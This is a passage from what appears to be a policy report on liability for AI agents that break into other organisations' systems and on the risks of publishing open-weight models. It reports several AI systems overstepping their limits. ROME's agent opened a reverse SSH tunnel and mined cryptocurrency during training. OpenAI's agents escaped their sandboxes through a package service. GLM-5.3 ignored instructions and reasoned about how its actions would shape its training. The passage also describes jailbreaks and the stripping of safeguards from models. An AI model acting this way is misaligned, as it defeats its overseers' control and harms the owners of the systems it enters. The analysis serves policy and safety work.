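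Services Australia might do better to sue in California, OpenAI's home state. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The claimant still has to prove carelessness.

Vicarious liability might avoid that. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even without knowing of it, but HSF Kramer says nobody yet knows whether the same will apply to AI agents. Software is not a legal person, so a court would first have to decide whether an agent can commit a wrong for which its operator is liable.

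In many places, product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, expressly includes software. But it compensates individuals, not government agencies, and a model still in training isn't on the market. Even for a model on sale, the claimant would have to prove a defect. OpenAI might say that an agent that persistently looks for data is working as designed. The better argument for the claimant is that people are entitled to expect an agent not to break into computers.

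A related claim, failure to warn, would help a business that bought an agent without being told it might enter other companies' systems. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts such claims, though negligence may eventually be the main one. Services Australia had bought nothing from OpenAI for this task, so a better warning would not have helped it.

### Who should pay when nobody was careless?

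Under strict liability, Services Australia would need to prove only that OpenAI's agent caused the damage and how much the damage cost. OpenAI's own email would largely establish causation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable or liable only if they fail to take reasonable precautions. The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act raises the same question in the United States.

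The main argument for strict liability is about incentives. Suppose a stronger sandbox costs $3 million a year and prevents $8 million of expected damage to outsiders. A developer that always pays for the damage will buy the sandbox. If victims can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, the sandbox saves the developer much less:

0.25 × $8 million = $2 million

It then costs more than it saves. The numbers are hypothetical, but when the evidence is abroad, the total damage is likely to be much greater than the damage for which carelessness can be proved.

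Strict liability has a similar weakness if victims never learn who attacked them. Services Australia didn't know about the breach until OpenAI wrote to it, so under strict liability OpenAI could have avoided paying damages by staying silent. A country that adopts strict liability therefore also needs a duty to report, with a penalty for concealment well above the likely damages.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, argues that developers would invest much more in safeguards if they were liable regardless of fault. It proposes both civil and criminal liability on this basis. The case for civil liability is stronger, because criminal punishment normally implies blame. The offence Australia is considering would at least spare a company that had taken reasonable steps.

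Opponents can fairly object that a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one after an accident, and might cut back on tests that reveal dangerous abilities. Responsibility may also be split among the companies that made the model, built the agent and put it to use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which interface suggests as a parallel, moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough.

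In the Medicare case, OpenAI trained the model, ran the agent and set the task, and Services Australia had agreed to none of it, so nobody else shared the blame. Strict liability is therefore easiest to justify for agents in training and testing, and lawmakers could start there while they work out how to divide responsibility for agents that customers use.

Insurance could make the rule more workable. An insurer might refuse cover until an outside team had tried to break out of the developer's sandbox, and charge less to developers with good records. But insurers have few past incidents to base prices on, and a policy that pays for everything would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. Requiring the developer to bear the first part of each loss would preserve some of that incentive. Existing policies may not cover such damage, and HSF Kramer advises companies that use agents to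 check theirs.

No form of liability works well for harm that exceeds what a developer can pay. Imagine a company worth $500 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage:

Expected damage: 0.001 × $2,000 billion = $2 billion

Most the company can expect to lose: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

Three quarters of the risk falls on other people. No insurer could cover a loss of that size, and money cannot compensate people who have died. For such risks, a government needs rules that stop a dangerous test before it begins.

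Damages are also a weak deterrent when the harm is very small. Damages for a few weeks of work at Services Australia would be trivial for OpenAI, although the same weakness in its controls might have let an agent do much worse. Fines can better reflect that danger, but they are harder to collect abroad. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment for damages, but generally not a foreign fine. Australia's planned penalties would therefore work mainly against developers with assets in Australia or customers there they don't want to lose.

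### Early notice across borders

The duty to notify should begin when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its agent entered someone else's system without permission. A duty that depended on personal data or serious harm, as many existing duties do, would have missed the Medicare breach. The law could require notice only when an agent gets past an access control, uses someone else's credentials or runs commands on another organisation's server. Without that limit, developers would object that agents visit millions of websites and that reports of minor oddities would flood the authorities.

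A first notice within 24 hours could state only which system the agent broke into, when, by what method and whether it still has access. Details could follow in stages, as data-protection law already allows. The developer would have to preserve the full logs, since the victim may have deleted its own before it learns of the break-in. The developer would also have to monitor its agents' outgoing connections in real time to catch break-ins early.

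Governments would have to provide somewhere to send the notice. Each country could publish one contact point, staffed at all hours, that passes reports to the victim and national cyber security officials at the same time. A standard form would mark the report as a break-in by an agent, so nobody mistook it for a routine tip about a software flaw. The victim should get time to repair the flaw before anyone publishes it. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

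The developer's home government should receive a copy and be able to forward it, in case the developer has no office in the victim's country. For American companies, that would require a law allowing federal or state officials to share confidential incident reports with foreign counterparts. The five countries whose security agencies wrote joint guidance on agents in May could start with an agreement among themselves and send each other test notices to measure how long a real one would take to reach someone who can act on it.

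## Open-weight agents

OpenAI was able to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, though late, because it had run the agent and kept the records. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, strangers can run agents on them where the developer can't see them, and there may be nobody who has both the logs and a reason to send a warning. ROME, a Chinese model, got outside its sandbox during training, and anyone can now download it. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, is so good at hacking that its developer held back the weights for two weeks.

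### ROME's escape during training

A team affiliated with Alibaba built ROME, a fairly small model for coding agents, by further training a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that while ROME's agents were practising tasks, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

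The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a connection starts inside a protected network, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic lets it through, and a computer at the other end can then send commands back in. The agent had also diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

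Wang and colleagues regard this as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. Their explanation is less certain than the events, because mining does not obviously help an agent finish a coding task and it is unclear what the training rewarded. They also say their sandbox software restricts each sandbox's network access, yet a separate firewall caught the activity, so either those restrictions were missing from some runs or the agent got around them.

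The team then collected and generated examples of unsafe behaviour, planted traps such as malicious files in practice tasks, and trained the model on safe ways of completing them. FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, the download page for the weights, describes the model as built "with deployment-grade safety guarantees in mind". It lists coding scores but no safety test results, so a user cannot tell how well the safety training worked. FutureLivingLab chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter and redistribute the model. The page recorded only 62 downloads in a month, so ROME itself probably poses little danger.

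Its size is more of a problem for lawmakers. ROME uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have taken more than 500 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 × 10^14

The first stage of ROME's training used about 500 billion tokens. ROME falls far below every compute threshold in American and European law, although its agent did some of the same things as OpenAI's. *Let It Flow* appeared more than four months before an OpenAI agent first tried to get online through Artifactory, but it describes the escape in a subsection on training data. A short report to a regulator, required whatever the model's size, would have had a better chance of reaching other developers.

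### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to training done after the base model was complete, and says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

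On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known security flaws, Z.ai reports a score of 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting flaws is harder. On ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks with a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for Sol. Z.ai let the agents in these tests reach only a short list of websites, including the package registry pypi.org. This is far more restrictive than open internet access, but OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a service for fetching packages.

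Irregular, the firm whose test led Gemini into three real companies, tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. A company that downloads GLM-5.3 therefore shouldn't rely on written instructions to keep its agents within bounds.

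Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which the model reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and they want evaluators to look for it throughout training.

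Publishing the weights does not make that possible, because outsiders get the finished model but not the records of its training. Anyone who fine-tunes GLM-5.3 is also training it further, probably without checking for this kind of reasoning.

### How far open-weight agents trail

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models roughly three to seven months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

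Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January on its own index. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, estimates the lag at 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

The gap in hacking seems somewhat larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence, because it ran fewer long tests and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to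 ten months.

Not every test finds a larger gap in hacking than overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model six months behind overall and four months on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

If that last figure holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in July, should arrive by about February 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps by closed ones. All these estimates leave out unreleased models, such as the one that powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

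Lower prices partly make up for open-weight models' lag. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed.

### What a developer loses by publishing

| Control | Once the weights are public | Who can still use it |
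|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | They still work if they come before publication | The developer, outside evaluators and regulators |
| Monitoring | The developer sees only customers of its own service | Cloud companies and businesses, on their own machines |
| Blocking users | A blocked user can download the model | A cloud company can close an account |
| Filters around the model | Users can leave them out | Any company that offers the model as a service |
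| Updates | Users can keep the old version | Each user decides |
| Recall | Existing copies remain | A host can remove its copy, which hinders new downloads |

AISI emphasises that the developer loses these options permanently. Some users see this as an advantage, because a hospital or small business can build on a model without worrying that its supplier will change or withdraw it.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening or monitoring.

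A host such as Hugging Face could refuse to list a highly capable model until the developer supplied test results. Acting after publication is less useful because no host could find every copy. GLM-5.3's page recorded 410,074 downloads in a month, though many may be repeats or automated, and linked to 37 compressed versions.

Cloud companies have more influence over large models, because few people own the necessary hardware. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters need about 377 gigabytes of memory, and ROME's 31 billion need about 16:

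753 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes ≈ 377 gigabytes

31 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes ≈ 16 gigabytes

The first needs at least five H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which most users would rent. The second fits on one high-end gaming card. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent many advanced chips, and to act within hours when a victim reports an attack from their servers. These rules would be less intrusive than reading customers' work, but they would not cover a small model on someone's own computer.

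Businesses that run open-weight agents can still use least privilege, separate identities and human approval. The law can require honest businesses to use these controls, but it can only punish criminals afterwards.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Once a model's weights are published, only protections built into the model itself remain. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that someone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has none to reveal even if it stops refusing.

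In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could protect models against later tampering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter first looked for suspicious terms, and a second program then judged the documents that contained them. Filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute. They then tried to undo the protection by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

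That is a large improvement, but the attack was cheap:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do this in under nine hours. A determined group could train for much longer, although it would need enough good material on the subject. The models were also about a hundred times smaller than GLM-5.3, so developers of the largest models would have to repeat the experiment.

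The other limit, which matters more for agents, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. A chatbot's user would have to find that information, but an agent with a search tool can look for it itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat filtering as one of several layers of defence.

Tests of GLM-5.3 in 2026 suggest that developers are not yet releasing strong safeguards with their weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's test, in which the model refused nothing, supports their finding.

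Filtering training data is unlikely to work for coding. Most people have little use for a document on making a pathogen more dangerous, but repairing a security flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. When Irregular tested whether a model could find flaws planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Removing all that code from the training data might reduce this success, but it would also make the model bad at programming.

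Pretraining filters would also miss much of what GLM-5.3 learned. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by practising in controlled environments. A developer could leave out such practice, or reward the agent for repairing flaws but never for exploiting them. This would probably slow the growth of hacking skill but not stop it, because an agent that gets better at long programming tasks also gets better at planning an attack. Anyone with the weights and enough chips could also give the model the practice its developer left out.

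### Open weights in the law

The AI Act exempts open-source models from only some of its obligations. A developer qualifies by publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. It then doesn't have to provide technical documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, and a developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence restricts use, for example to research. ROME's Apache licence should qualify, as should the MIT licence that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists for GLM-5.2.

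The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, and the developer then has the full duties whether or not it publishes the weights. GLM-5.3's model card gives no figure for training compute, but the Commission could designate the model based on its capabilities. Designation would come too late to keep the weights private, though it could still oblige Z.ai to assess its next model properly.

Open weights also affect security at other companies. Under the Code of Practice, a developer need not protect a model's weights if anyone can download a more capable model. That is sensible for old models, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But it means that each strong open release reduces the number of closed models whose weights developers must protect.

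When someone modifies a model, the Commission asks how much compute the change took. The modifier becomes the new model's provider only if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 300 million tokens, as much as in the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take far less:

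6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) = 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a sixteen-thousandth of the limit, so someone could strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result without becoming its provider. The test spares thousands of people who make harmless modifications from paperwork. Lawmakers could keep it and add a separate duty for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model with systemic risk and distributes it, regardless of how much compute they use.

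California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer that trains above 10^26 FLOP has to publish a transparency report before it releases a model, whether or not the weights are open. Someone who modifies another company's model is covered only if their own training reaches the threshold. The law's incident-reporting rules work poorly once the weights are public. One trigger is unauthorised access to the weights, which cannot happen when everyone is allowed to download them, and the developer may never hear about harm caused by a copy on someone else's computer.

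The federal government has paid less attention to open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews before the September accord apparently did not cover them. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

Of the bills in Congress, MONITOR would suit open weights best, because it requires a licence before release, and refusing one afterwards would not work. Congress could amend FRONTIER to require developers to give, say, 60 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights, so that the Commerce Department had time to block publication. For SAFE's liability rule, lawmakers would have to decide who is liable after someone else has altered the developer's model. A fair rule would hold the original developer responsible for faults present at publication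 and the modifier responsible for any faults the changes introduced.

If OpenAI had published the weights of its research model before the Hugging Face breach, shutting the model down afterwards would have achieved little, because there would have been copies all over the world. If a stranger had run the agents, Hugging Face might still not know whose they were.

### Openness and withholding

Hugging Face is well placed to comment on open-weight agents because it is the main host of open-weight models and was itself the victim of an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and examined more than 17,000 recorded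 events in hours, a task that would usually take days. During the analysis, no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

The company says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an incident. Better access to closed models would solve part of the problem, and Cyber Daily reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme. But a victim may not want to send evidence of a break-in to an AI company, especially if that company's agents broke in.

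Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Research on Z.ai's models gives this view some support. Irregular, Apollo and two governments have all published findings on the models that Z.ai had no power to redact. METR, by contrast, can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

Openness also limits how much power a few companies hold. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Mozilla points to farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone, and to a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Cheap open models also put downward pressure on the prices of closed ones. These benefits are real, but most of Mozilla's examples don't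 require a model that can break into a company's computer systems. The largest open models also spread power less widely than the smallest, because few people can afford to run them.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks Delangue overstates the defensive argument that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't match a ransomware gang that changes its methods in a week. RubyGems took more than two months to fix the flaw that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit. If everyone gets the same tool on the same day, those who need months to repair their systems are at a disadvantage.

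A delay before release can help defenders. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai's two-week delay was responsible but too short for defenders to fix much. A better rule would apply only to the few open-weight models that do well in tests of hacking or weapons research. Developers would give vetted defenders early access to these models, including copies that defenders could run on their own servers under strict security. They would publish the weights only after an outside team had tried to remove the safeguards and defenders had had several months to fix the vulnerabilities they found. Some models might never qualify for release, for example if they could help a novice make a biological weapon, because a software update can't protect people from a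 disease.

The hardest objection is that one country cannot stop the release of another's models. An American ban would have stopped the release of Amazon Ergo but left the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone. The United States and the EU could require hosts and cloud companies in their markets to refuse untested models, wherever the developer is based. Chinese hosts could still offer them, so this would mainly deter businesses and casual users. Keeping the most dangerous weights private everywhere would require an agreement that includes China. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese developer also sees the risk.
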